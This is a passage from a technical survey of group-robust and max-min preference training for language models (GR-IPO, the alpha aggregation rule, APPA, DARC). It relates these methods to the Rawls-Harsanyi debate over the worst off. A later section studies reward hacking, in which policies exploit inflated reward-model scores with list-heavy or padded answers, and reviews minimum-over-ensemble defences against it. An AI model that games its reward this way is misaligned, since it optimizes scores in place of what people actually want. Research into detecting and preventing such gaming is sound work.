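However, the groups in these main experiments didn't disagree. The published formulas swap both the order of the features and the true weights on them between the groups. These swaps cancel, so every action has the same reward for both groups. The policy lacks capacity because it has one set of weights for both feature orders, and weights that suit one group are wrong for the other's features. The experiments therefore show that group-robust training can manage a shortage of capacity, but they provide little evidence about how it handles conflicting values.

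A variant in the appendix comes closer to that. Both groups have the same features but different true weights, so their preferences differ and the policy can't distinguish the groups. The results were more mixed. When the groups differed in size but not difficulty, GR-IPO only matched inverse-size weights. When they differed in difficulty, it had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error. Group-robust DPO had the lowest reward error. The team attributes GR-IPO's result to overfitting. But the validation data weren't used in training, so the result also suggests that a group's loss can improve while its reward gets worse.

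### Survey answers from five countries

The language model experiment used Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of national survey results. Each prompt gave a multiple-choice question and asked for the opinion of people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China or Japan, and the model replied with a letter. The country's most popular answer was the chosen response, and a random other answer was the rejected one. The team used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and compared GR-IPO with ordinary IPO over five seeds.

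GR-IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-performing group, and the five groups' losses were closer together. During training, the weights rose for groups 2 and 5, which started with the lowest accuracy, and fell for the others. Group 5 is probably Japan, which had the most data, so weighting groups by inverse size would have reduced its influence. The experiment didn't test inverse-size weighting.

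The weights moved slowly, with a step size of 0.0000005. With β = 0.01, the loss on every comparison starts at 50² = 2,500 because the policy initially matches the reference policy. If every country's weight were 0.2, one comparison from Egypt, which supplied 570 of the 2,539 items, would raise Egypt's weight to about 0.2009. Training ran for tens of thousands of steps, so these small changes could add up.

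How much the worst group gained is less certain. The paper shows these results in charts, and the axis for the lowest accuracy, marked at 0.70 and 0.75, suggests a difference of a few percentage points. A tenth of the data is about 57 items for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of five or six points. Averaging over five seeds reduces the variation between training runs, but if the seeds share a test set, it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few questions. GR-IPO also used twice the learning rate of ordinary IPO, though the team tuned both.

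The task also doesn't directly test whether a model serves different people fairly. The prompt names the country, so a model could in principle answer correctly for all five countries, and the task measures how evenly it learns to do so. Using only each country's most popular answer hides disagreement within the country. A model that does well has learned, for example, what most Egyptians say in surveys, which may not be what an Egyptian user wants from a chatbot.

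### Limits and the trade-off parameter

Ramesh and colleagues write that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. It also needs to know the groups in advance, and it may improve the worst group at the expense of the average or the best one. For developers who find the pure worst case too strict, they propose a mixture:

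$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$$

The μ_g are fixed weights that sum to one, and χ ranges from 0, which gives a weighted average, to 1, which gives the worst case. Group g's effective weight is (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g, which limits how far the adversary can shift the weights. With five groups, equal μ_g and χ = 0.6, every group's weight stays between 0.08 and 0.68.

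In the simulation with groups of unequal size and difficulty, raising χ from 0 to 1 steadily lowered the highest group loss and raised the average loss. The team leaves open how to choose χ for a particular application.

### Extensions, and other methods called robust

Later work has mostly extended the idea instead of repeating the Gemma-2B test. *FairPO* (2025) applies the objective to multi-label classification. *TPO* (2026) lets the adversary shift which prompts appear and how likely people are to prefer each response, as well as the weights on groups. For shifts in these preferences, *TPO* derives an exact formula that adds a penalty based on the policy's margin between the two responses, with a separate strength for each group.

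Two other papers develop group DRO itself. *STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that reweighting every group can amplify noise when each has few observations, and that preference datasets often have this problem. It increases weight only for persistently difficult groups, and proposes applying this to preference training. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* (Jung, Lee and colleagues) addresses groups whose data may change after training, some more than others. Its method learns how much change to allow for in each group.

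Other methods called "robust DPO" don't protect groups at all. They guard against wrong labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the adversary acts separately on each pair of responses. If q is the estimated chance that people prefer the first response, the adversary may replace it with any p for which

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

and picks the one that makes the policy's loss highest. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, a policy that favors the first response has to train as if only 67% of people preferred it. This makes the policy less confident, and it does so in the same way whether the other 20% made mistakes or belong to a minority with different tastes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes another such method, rDPO, which also adds a worst-case term to handle noisy or uncertain preferences.

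Group robustness and robustness to label noise can have quite different effects on the same data. If many of one group's labels are wrong, its loss stays high and group-robust DPO gives it more weight. A method designed for label noise would keep the group's weight the same and rely less on its labels.

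## Rules between the average and the minimum

A weighted sum allows a loss for one group whenever the others gain enough, while max-min never allows a loss for the worst-off group, however much the others would gain. Several rules fall between these two, and the reasons for wanting one come from an older argument in moral philosophy and economics.

### The argument over the worst off

The best-known argument for putting the worst off first is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971). Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own social position, talents or interests. He argues that behind this "veil of ignorance" they would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, and so would judge each arrangement by how it treats its least advantaged members.

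Rawls thinks maximin makes sense only when people can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. He applies it to income, opportunities and other basic goods, not to satisfaction.

Sen criticized the utilitarian alternative in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Suppose a disability means that one person gets half as much welfare from any income as another. Maximizing total welfare then gives the disabled person less income, because the other person benefits more from the same money. Sen proposed that a fair rule should give the disabled person more income than the other. Preference training can face a similar problem if the model writes one group's language badly. Training may raise that group's reward slowly, so a policy trained on the average reward improves mainly for the other groups. But Sen's principle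 requires only that the worse-off person receive more, which is a much weaker requirement than giving that person absolute priority.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues against giving absolute priority to the worst off. In one example, a doctor has two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor treats the cancer patient, who is worse off either way. In another example, society can pay for a gifted student's training in mathematics or for lessons that would bring a severely disabled person only a trivial improvement. Maximin requires paying for the lessons, however many students lose their education as a result.

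Rawls accepted such implications because he thought that sacrificing one person's interests for a larger total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that the same objection applies to maximin, because if passing over a small need treats someone as a means, passing over a large one does so even more. Rawls also replied, in a 1974 article, that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for social institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi found this inept, since a health service that allocates care to hundreds of thousands of people faces the same choice as the doctor.

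Harsanyi had used a veil of ignorance in the 1950s, but he assumed that people behind it would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone and would therefore maximize average welfare. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement over probabilities reflects different moral ideals rather than a technical mistake on either side. Rawls's setup represents autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for the total.

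For a language model, the argument from unknown probabilities is weak, because a developer usually has some idea of how large each group is. The argument from intolerable outcomes depends on what the rewards measure. It has some force if a low reward means medical advice that a group can't safely follow, but almost none if it means an unfunny joke. Harsanyi also conceded that maximin is a useful approximation for studying taxation, partly because it needs few detailed comparisons between people's welfare. Reward models lack this advantage, because they don't show which group has the lowest level of welfare.

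### Four intermediate rules

Let u_1, …, u_K be the rewards that a response, or a policy on average, gives to K groups.

The **power mean** with exponent p is

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean of the rewards, with exponent p, equals the average at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. It requires positive rewards, but scores from a Bradley-Terry model can be zero or negative.

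**Nash welfare** is the product of the groups' rewards, and it ranks options as the power mean does when p approaches zero. Only percentage changes affect the ranking, so doubling one group's reward makes up for halving another's. The groups don't need a common unit, because multiplying one group's rewards by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same amount. They do need a zero point, which in John Nash's theory of bargaining is what each side would get without an agreement. The rule subtracts this amount from each side's reward before multiplying.

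**Leximin** compares two outcomes by their worst-off groups first. If those tie, it compares the second-worst-off groups, and so on. The minimum alone ranks rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) equally, whereas leximin ranks the second higher. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favored this version when a more specific rule was needed.

The last rule averages exponentials and takes the logarithm. It comes from Chanwoo Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (a different team from the Park and colleagues who ran the maze and traffic-light experiments):

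$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(u) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\alpha u_k}\right)$$

At α = 0 the plain average replaces the formula, and as α goes to minus infinity the formula approaches the minimum. Positive values of α move the result toward the maximum.

The table shows which properties each rule has. Nash welfare and power means apply to positive rewards. The power means have p below 1, and α is negative.

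| Rule | Any group's gain counts | Prefers a more equal split of the same total | Same ranking if all rewards rise by a constant | Same ranking if all rewards are rescaled together | No sudden reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Yes | Indifferent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare, power mean | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| α rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum | No | Only if the lowest reward rises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
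| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A tiny change in reward can reverse leximin's preference because the other groups' rewards count only when the lowest rewards are exactly equal. Leximin prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4999, 100), but raising 0.4999 to 0.5 reverses that preference.

Chanwoo Park and colleagues recommend the α rule because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. Four of them are the table's columns other than the one on rescaling. The other two require the rule to treat everyone alike and to ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. They state that only this family of rules satisfies all six, and that replacing the axiom about constants with one about rescaling leads to power means.

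The α rule prefers equal splits only when α is negative, though the formula allows any value. The constant must also be the same for every group. The published axiom lets it differ between people, but the α rule doesn't satisfy that version. The rule therefore doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary constants in separately trained reward models.

### One choice under each rule

Suppose response A gives two groups rewards of (1.0, 0.10) and response B gives them (0.20, 0.12). Choosing B over A lowers group one's reward by 0.80 and raises group two's by 0.02, a forty-to-one exchange of the kind Harsanyi had in mind.

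| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.550 | 0.160 | A |
| Nash product | 0.100 | 0.024 | A |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.182 | 0.150 | A |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 0.141 | 0.146 | B |
| α rule, α = −10 | 0.169 | 0.152 | A |
| α rule, α = −50 | 0.114 | 0.133 | B |
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.120 | B |
| Leximin | 0.10, then 1.0 | 0.12, then 0.20 | B |

The α rule switches from A to B at about α = −14, and the power mean switches at about p = −1.8. The average here gives each group equal weight. Harsanyi would give each person equal weight, and that average would also favor B if group two made up more than about 97.6% of the people.

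The α rule's value exceeds the minimum by at most ln K / |α|. With two groups, that is 0.069 at α = −10 and 0.014 at α = −50. Since the two minimums differ by 0.02, the rule must agree with max-min once α is below about −35. A developer can use this bound to decide how small a difference in the minimum should determine the choice.

The right α depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all the rewards by five at α = −10 has the same effect as changing α to −50, so it changes the choice from A to B. An α that works well for one set of reward models may be far too strict or too lax for another.

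The minimum is also easy for one person to manipulate. Chanwoo Park and colleagues show this with labelers who report how strongly they favor each of two answers, as probabilities that add up to one. Everyone reports 20% for the first answer except one labeler, who truly favors it at 60%. The minimum rule takes the lowest number reported for each answer and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the first answer 33%. If that labeler instead reports 87%, the first answer gets the 60% they wanted. This works with any number of labelers. Under averaging with 100 labelers, even a report of 100% would move the result only from 20.4% to 20.8%. To discourage such misreporting, Park and colleagues design a scheme that charges labelers for the harm their reports do to others.

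Their experiments provide little evidence about which α to choose. They combined rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries at five values of α and presented sample outputs.

### An adversary with a limited budget

The α rule can also be seen as a gentler form of the contest behind max-min. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, prove a general result that, applied to groups and negative α, reads

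$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(u) = \min_{w\in\Delta}\left\{\sum_{k} w_k u_k + \frac{1}{|\alpha|}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\text{equal weights})\right\}$$

The adversary still chooses weights to make the total as low as possible, but the total now includes a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The total is lowest when group k's weight is proportional to e^(αu_k). At α = −10, a group whose reward is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times the other group's weight. As α goes to minus infinity, the penalty falls to zero and the adversary can put all the weight on the worst-off group. The trade-off parameter in group-robust DPO also restrains the adversary, but with a fixed limit on each weight instead of a penalty.

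*DARC* chooses among finished responses without retraining the model. It frames the problem as one of risk, treating the satisfaction of a randomly chosen rater as uncertain. Its main measure, the entropic value, applies the α rule across raters. (The paper writes β for the size of α. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) When the variation comes from people with different tastes, the entropic value is a rule between the average and the minimum.

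Some versions of *DARC* don't fit that description. They limit or penalize the "risk premium", the average minus the entropic value. At α = −10, response A has a premium of 0.381, so a limit of 0.1 would exclude it even though its entropic value is higher than B's. The same limit would allow (0.20, 0.10) but exclude (1.0, 0.10), although the first is much worse for one group and better for nobody. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the standard deviation has the same defect. Neither the average nor the minimum would rank the worse response higher, so these measures penalize inequality itself and don't belong on a scale between the two.

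The source of the variation also matters. Responses rarely have several ratings each, so Zou and colleagues usually estimate disagreement from how a reward model's scores change under small perturbations. They check this substitute against human disagreement. Still, a response can make one reward model's scores unstable without dividing people, and caution about unstable scores is closer to ensemble methods than to protecting a group.

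### Aiming at a target set

Training on a power mean directly is awkward. The exact solution for a weighted sum, a product of policies trained for each objective, no longer applies, and every change of exponent requires new training. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, avoid this by turning the rule into a target. For objectives with weights w_i, they define the set of reward vectors that are good enough:

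$$W = \left\{z \ge 0 : \Big(\sum_i w_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \ge c\right\}$$

They then look for a policy whose expected rewards, minus the KL penalty, lie as close to W as possible. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the current reward vector and find the nearest point in W.
2. Use the direction from the current vector to that point as new weights on the objectives, rescaled to sum to one.
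3. Find the best policy for a weighted sum with those weights.

Existing methods can handle the last step. In their experiments, Xiong and Singh mix the probabilities of policies already trained for each objective, as MPO does, so changing p or the weights requires almost no training.

For the minimum, W contains every vector whose rewards are all at least c. Each objective's new weight is proportional to how far its reward falls below c, and objectives that have reached c get no weight. If c = 0.5 and the current rewards are (0.1, 0.4), the shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.1, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

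The result depends on the threshold c. Xiong and Singh prove that it is close to the max-min solution if c is close to the best achievable minimum. If c is too low, many policies reach the target and the method can't distinguish them. If c is far too high, every objective falls short by a similar amount, the weights become nearly equal, and the method approaches a plain average. For example, response B is closer to the target when c is 0.2, with a distance of 0.08 compared with 0.10 for response A. When c is 0.5, A is closer, with a distance of 0.40 compared with 0.48 for B, although the target is still stated as a minimum.

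In both comparisons with max-min training on Llama 2-7B, projection fell short of its threshold, so it was minimizing a combined shortfall rather than maximizing the minimum reward. This may explain the mixed results. For harmlessness and humor, with a threshold of 1.5, max-min training had the higher minimum, with rewards of (1.530, 1.146) compared with (1.097, 1.297) for projection. For harmlessness and helpfulness, with a threshold of 0.5, projection scored higher on both rewards, with (0.034, 0.497) compared with (−0.135, 0.393) for max-min training.

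With p = 0.5, projection came closer to the target than three alternatives in nine of ten settings. Two of the alternatives optimize weighted sums rather than this target. The third trained directly on the power mean after replacing negative rewards with zero. It did badly in most settings, possibly because a policy gets no signal for improving a reward that stays below zero. Projection avoids this problem because a vector with negative entries still has a distance from W.

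#### Groups that follow different rules

The method also lets each group have its own weights, exponent and threshold, and therefore its own target set. One group might want helpfulness above all, while another insists that no objective fall below a minimum. Xiong and Singh offer two ways to serve such groups together.

The first, consensus, aims for the points that lie in every group's set. The second raises each group's squared distance from its own set to a power q, then adds up the results. At q = 1 this is a weighted sum of the squared distances, and larger values of q give more influence to the groups farthest from their targets. The choice between average and minimum therefore also arises across groups.

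All the groups share one reward model per objective, so the method can represent disagreement about how much harmlessness matters, but not about what counts as harmful. Each group's weights on the objectives needn't be known in advance, because Xiong and Singh estimate them by asking the group which objective differs most between two responses.

With two groups, consensus came closer to the target than a version of max-min training in three of five settings for harmlessness and humor, and in four of five for harmlessness and helpfulness. The harmlessness and helpfulness test effectively had only one group, because the second group required only that neither reward be negative, which the first group's target already guarantees. The distances to the target in that test are almost identical to those from the single-group experiment.

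### Adjusting the weights as groups catch up

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adapts the α rule to federated training, where each group keeps its preference data private and sends only scores to the developer.

The policy answers a batch of survey questions, and every group scores each answer between 0 and 1. A fixed model that predicts the group's own survey responses produces these scores. APPA then updates a running score for each group, h_g, which is 80% the old value and 20% the group's average in the new batch. The weights come from the running scores recorded before this update:

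$$w_g = \frac{e^{-10\,h_g}}{\sum_{j} e^{-10\,h_j}}$$

Two groups with running scores of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. As the second group catches up, its weight falls. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the average of e^(w_g r_g) over the groups, where w_g is group g's weight and r_g is its score for the answer.

This formula resembles the α rule but has positive exponents, so within a single response it slightly favors groups with higher scores. Only the weights protect groups that lag behind. They are exactly the weights that the adversary in the α rule would choose at α = −10 if the rule were applied to the running scores. APPA is therefore roughly the α rule at α = −10, applied to each group's recent average instead of to each response.

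APPA also calculates a fairness index, which is 1 when all groups give an answer the same score and falls as the scores spread out. Once the index reaches 0.99, meaning scores typically differ from their average by about 10%, APPA switches to a plain average to avoid needless corrections.

#### Results on two surveys

Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with training on the average and on the minimum. They used GlobalOpinionQA, where the groups are countries, and OpinionQA, where they are demographic groups in the United States. In one task, the model estimated what share of a group would choose each answer. In the other, it ranked the answers by popularity. It had to give one response for all groups. Each cell in the table shows the mean score over groups, then the lowest group's score, on held-out questions.

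| Survey, task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Average | Minimum | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global, shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.786, 0.779 | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Global, shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785, 0.781 | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Global, shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730, 0.724 | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| U.S., shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.835, 0.714 | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
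| U.S., shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722, 0.601 | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |
| Global, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.339, 0.329 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Global, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461, 0.450 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Global, ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360, 0.351 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |
| U.S., ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.471, 0.318 | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
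| U.S., ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402, 0.253 | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |
| U.S., ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366, 0.239 | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.450, 0.230 |

APPA gave the lowest group a higher score than minimum training did in nine of these eleven settings. Its largest advantage over averaging was 28%, for Gemma on the global ranking task. Minimum training still gave the lowest group a higher score than averaging did in eight of the eleven.

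Minimum training beat APPA for the lowest group when Llama and Qwen ranked answers to the U.S. survey. In a twelfth setting, where Qwen estimated shares for that survey, minimum training also had the higher mean, 0.823 to 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that Qwen was too small to respond well to the adaptive weights. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the same model did better with APPA on the global survey.

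Many of the differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the tables don't report variation between training runs. The group scores are easier to trust than the fairness index, which is hard to interpret. On the global survey's share task, the index is 0.030 lower for averaging than for minimum training with all three models, even though the gap between the mean and the lowest group is almost the same.

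The comparison doesn't show which part of APPA helps. The average and the minimum are the two ends of the α rule, and the experiments test no fixed α between them. A moderate fixed value might have done as well without keeping running scores. The switch to plain averaging probably had no effect in the ranking tasks, where the final fairness index never exceeded 0.9.

### How training on the minimum can lower it

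An exact max-min policy has the highest possible minimum by definition. If APPA ends with a higher minimum than training on the minimum does, that training either optimized a different quantity or failed to reach its optimum, and both are likely here.

APPA's training formula computes one reward for each answer, so minimum training presumably used the lowest group's score for that answer. The evaluation averages each group's scores over all questions and takes the lowest average. As in the earlier example with two prompts, taking the minimum for each answer favors weak compromises and can leave every group with a lower average. APPA's running scores are averages over many questions, so they are closer to the evaluation's measure.

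The minimum also discards information by ignoring every score but the lowest. Groups often want many of the same things, such as a plausible estimate in the right format, so every group's score is evidence of whether an answer is good. Suppose each of eight groups scores an answer by its shared quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation is then about 0.035 for the average score and 0.061 for the lowest. The lowest score is therefore about 1.7 times as noisy, and training on it may improve answers more slowly for every group, including the worst-off.

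In the ranking tasks, the training signal may sometimes disappear. A group gives credit only for answers in the position where it would put them. If a ranking puts no answer where one group would, the minimum is zero, however well the ranking suits the other groups. When most of the rankings the model tries score zero, the reward doesn't distinguish the better ones from the worse. This could help explain why training on the minimum left the lowest group slightly worse off than before reinforcement learning in three of the six ranking settings.

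## What worst-case aggregation costs

Some of the losses in APPA's comparison came from a weak training signal or from taking the minimum at the wrong step, and a better algorithm could avoid them. Other drawbacks would remain even if training reached the exact max-min policy.

### The price in average reward

The derivation of the worst-case weights also shows how much average reward max-min gives up. Let η be the groups' population shares, and let π_η be the policy that maximizes the sum with those weights. Any other policy falls short of π_η's penalized reward by β times its divergence from π_η. The max-min policy π_{w*} therefore costs the population

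$$\text{Price} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{w^*}\,\|\,\pi_{\eta}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. In the earlier example with three responses, β = 0.1 and an 80% majority, this comes to 0.158. (The loss in reward alone was larger, 0.217, but the max-min policy also pays a smaller KL penalty.) The price is low whenever the two policies would write much the same responses.

How far the max-min and average-reward objectives differ depends on whether a good compromise exists. The table shows how much average reward max-min loses, ignoring the KL penalty, when response A gives the two groups rewards of (1, 0), B gives them (0, 1), and a compromise C gives both the same reward.

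| Reward from C | Majority of 60% | Majority of 80% | Majority of 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 or less | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The price rises with the size of the majority, and it disappears once the compromise is good enough that the average favors it too.

Max-min also lowers the average reward more when one group is hard to please, even if the groups are equally large. Suppose response A gives group one a reward of 10, response B gives group two a reward of 1, and neither gives the other group anything. Max-min chooses B 91% of the time, so each group gets an expected reward of 0.91. Always choosing A would give an average of 5 across the two groups. Harsanyi's objection applies fully here if the two rewards are in the same units, but pairwise choices can't establish that they are.

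Experiments outside language modeling show the same trade-off. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), an agent moves around a small graph whose nodes reward different groups, while a "regulator" looks for groups whose reward is below a guaranteed minimum. The agent easily met a low minimum. As the minimum rose, total reward fell and the groups' rewards converged until they were equal.

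*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that adding a fairness penalty to PPO left both groups with less reward than ordinary PPO, including the group the penalty was supposed to help. Pursuing equality can lower every group's reward in this way, but an exact max-min policy would not, because that would also lower the minimum. Approximate training on the minimum may still lower every group's reward, as some of the results from Srewa and colleagues suggest.

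In other cases, worst-case aggregation barely lowers average quality. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports average scores of about 0.90 to 0.95 and lowest-group scores of about 0.89 to 0.94 for adaptive weights in its best settings, which left little gap between the average and the lowest group. When Zou and colleagues used *DARC* to select responses cautiously, disagreement fell and average quality stayed competitive. The average human score rose on the prompts that divided raters most. Cautious selection can raise the average this way if some of the responses it rejects scored well only because of scoring errors.

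A defender of max-min can accept all of this, since the rule is designed to trade a lower average for a higher minimum. The objection is stronger when the average falls a lot and the minimum rises only a little. A developer can check this by training one policy on each objective and comparing every group's reward.

### Errors in the rewards

Taking a minimum picks out measurement errors as well as badly served groups. Suppose a policy serves five groups equally well, and each group's estimated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate is then 0.12 below the truth on average. With twenty groups, it is 0.19 below. Training favors the group whose reward is most underestimated, although that group is no worse off than the others.

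Errors from the batch of responses change at every step and mostly cancel, but a reward model's own errors persist. If a group's reward model scores every response too low, the error acts like the arbitrary constants described earlier: it shifts the max-min policy toward that group but doesn't change the best policy under a weighted sum. Errors that vary between responses affect both rules, but a weighted sum keeps the faulty model at its fixed weight, whereas max-min can give it nearly all the weight. Small groups are the most likely source of such errors, so Mukherjee and colleagues question whether MaxMin-RLHF stays fair when minority data are scarce.

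Work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has documented a related weakness, sensitivity to outliers. *DORO* (2021) compared DRO with ordinary training on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. DRO had lower average and worst-case accuracy, and both fluctuated during training. The loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimizer was working. Removing outliers from the data made DRO accurate and stable, and flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data brought the problems back. The intuition, according to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), is that outliers can pull the worst-case distribution far from the process that produced the data.

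That version of DRO lets the adversary concentrate on individual examples. Group-robust methods are less sensitive to bad labels because their adversary can only reweight whole groups, and one absurd label in a group of 500 barely changes the group's average. They are vulnerable when a group is small or when a clustering algorithm has put the careless annotators in their own cluster.

The remedy in *DORO* is to drop the worst-fitting examples at each update. With preference data, this could discard the minority that a worst-case objective is meant to protect, because a pooled model fits a minority's choices worst. If a minority with opposed tastes supplies 4% of the comparisons, a filter that drops the worst 5% could remove all of them. Filtering within each group avoids this if the groups are right.

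Guarantees against corrupted data need the same adjustment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) uses a standard model in which an adversary may replace any fraction ε of the samples, with ε below one half. If ε is 1%, the adversary can corrupt 5% of the labels in a group that makes up 20% of the dataset, but all the labels in a group that makes up 1%, so no method can recover the smaller group's preferences from its labels.

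### The minimum as a safeguard against reward hacking

Researchers do recommend the minimum as protection against errors, but for ensembles, in which several reward models estimate the same reward. Taking the lowest score prevents reward hacking, where a policy exploits scores that are too high, as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

Coste and colleagues provided early evidence in 2023, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment to produce the labels and measure the results. With PPO, taking the minimum score across reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it without some KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably hurt performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which did hurt performance. They add that the minimum can sometimes be too conservative.

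Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained T5 models with five random seeds and fine-tuned each into reward models. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task, choosing the best of many samples by average score beat the starting model 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with only different fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, though it slightly beat the mean for smaller models on the summarization task.

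Before taking any minimum, Eisenstein and colleagues also had to address the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each model's scores for each prompt. They added a term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* also centers the rewards before taking its minimum. Centering is easier to justify for an ensemble than for groups, because the models in an ensemble are all supposed to agree.

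Some reward hacks inflated the scores from every model in the ensemble. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. No rule for combining scores can fix this, because all five scores are inflated, including the lowest.

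#### What later theory adds

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of reward models grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the policy trained on the models' expected score. This is the right policy if the models' errors cancel on average. But adding models does not remove a bias they all share, so in that case the policy approaches the one trained on the biased reward.

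Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on this. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if flattering answers were one point better. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that a response is safe, and some outside check is necessary.

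*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives both the mean and the minimum from the α rule given earlier, with α = −1/β. A very large β gives the mean, a very small β gives the minimum, and values in between give intermediate results. Suppose four models score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives 0.18 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.1, so at the lower setting the fifth model's score almost determines the result. A common approximation, which subtracts the variance over 2β from the mean, gives 0.2 and −3.4, and the second figure is far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because five scores provide little information about the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance.

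A worst-case objective can distinguish between policies only if the reward functions it considers are limited. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies for the worst reward function that is still correlated with the one available. If that function can take any form, it can assign very low reward to whatever the data don't cover, so almost every policy looks equally bad. Restricting it to linear functions of known features makes it possible to compare policies again. Max-min over groups already has such a limit, because the adversary can only combine the K reward models it is given.

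*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when reasoning models later continued training online. This result concerns the strength of the penalty in the first stage, not the use of a minimum across reward models, but it is a reason to test a cautious method together with the training that will follow it.

#### Why this evidence doesn't carry over to groups

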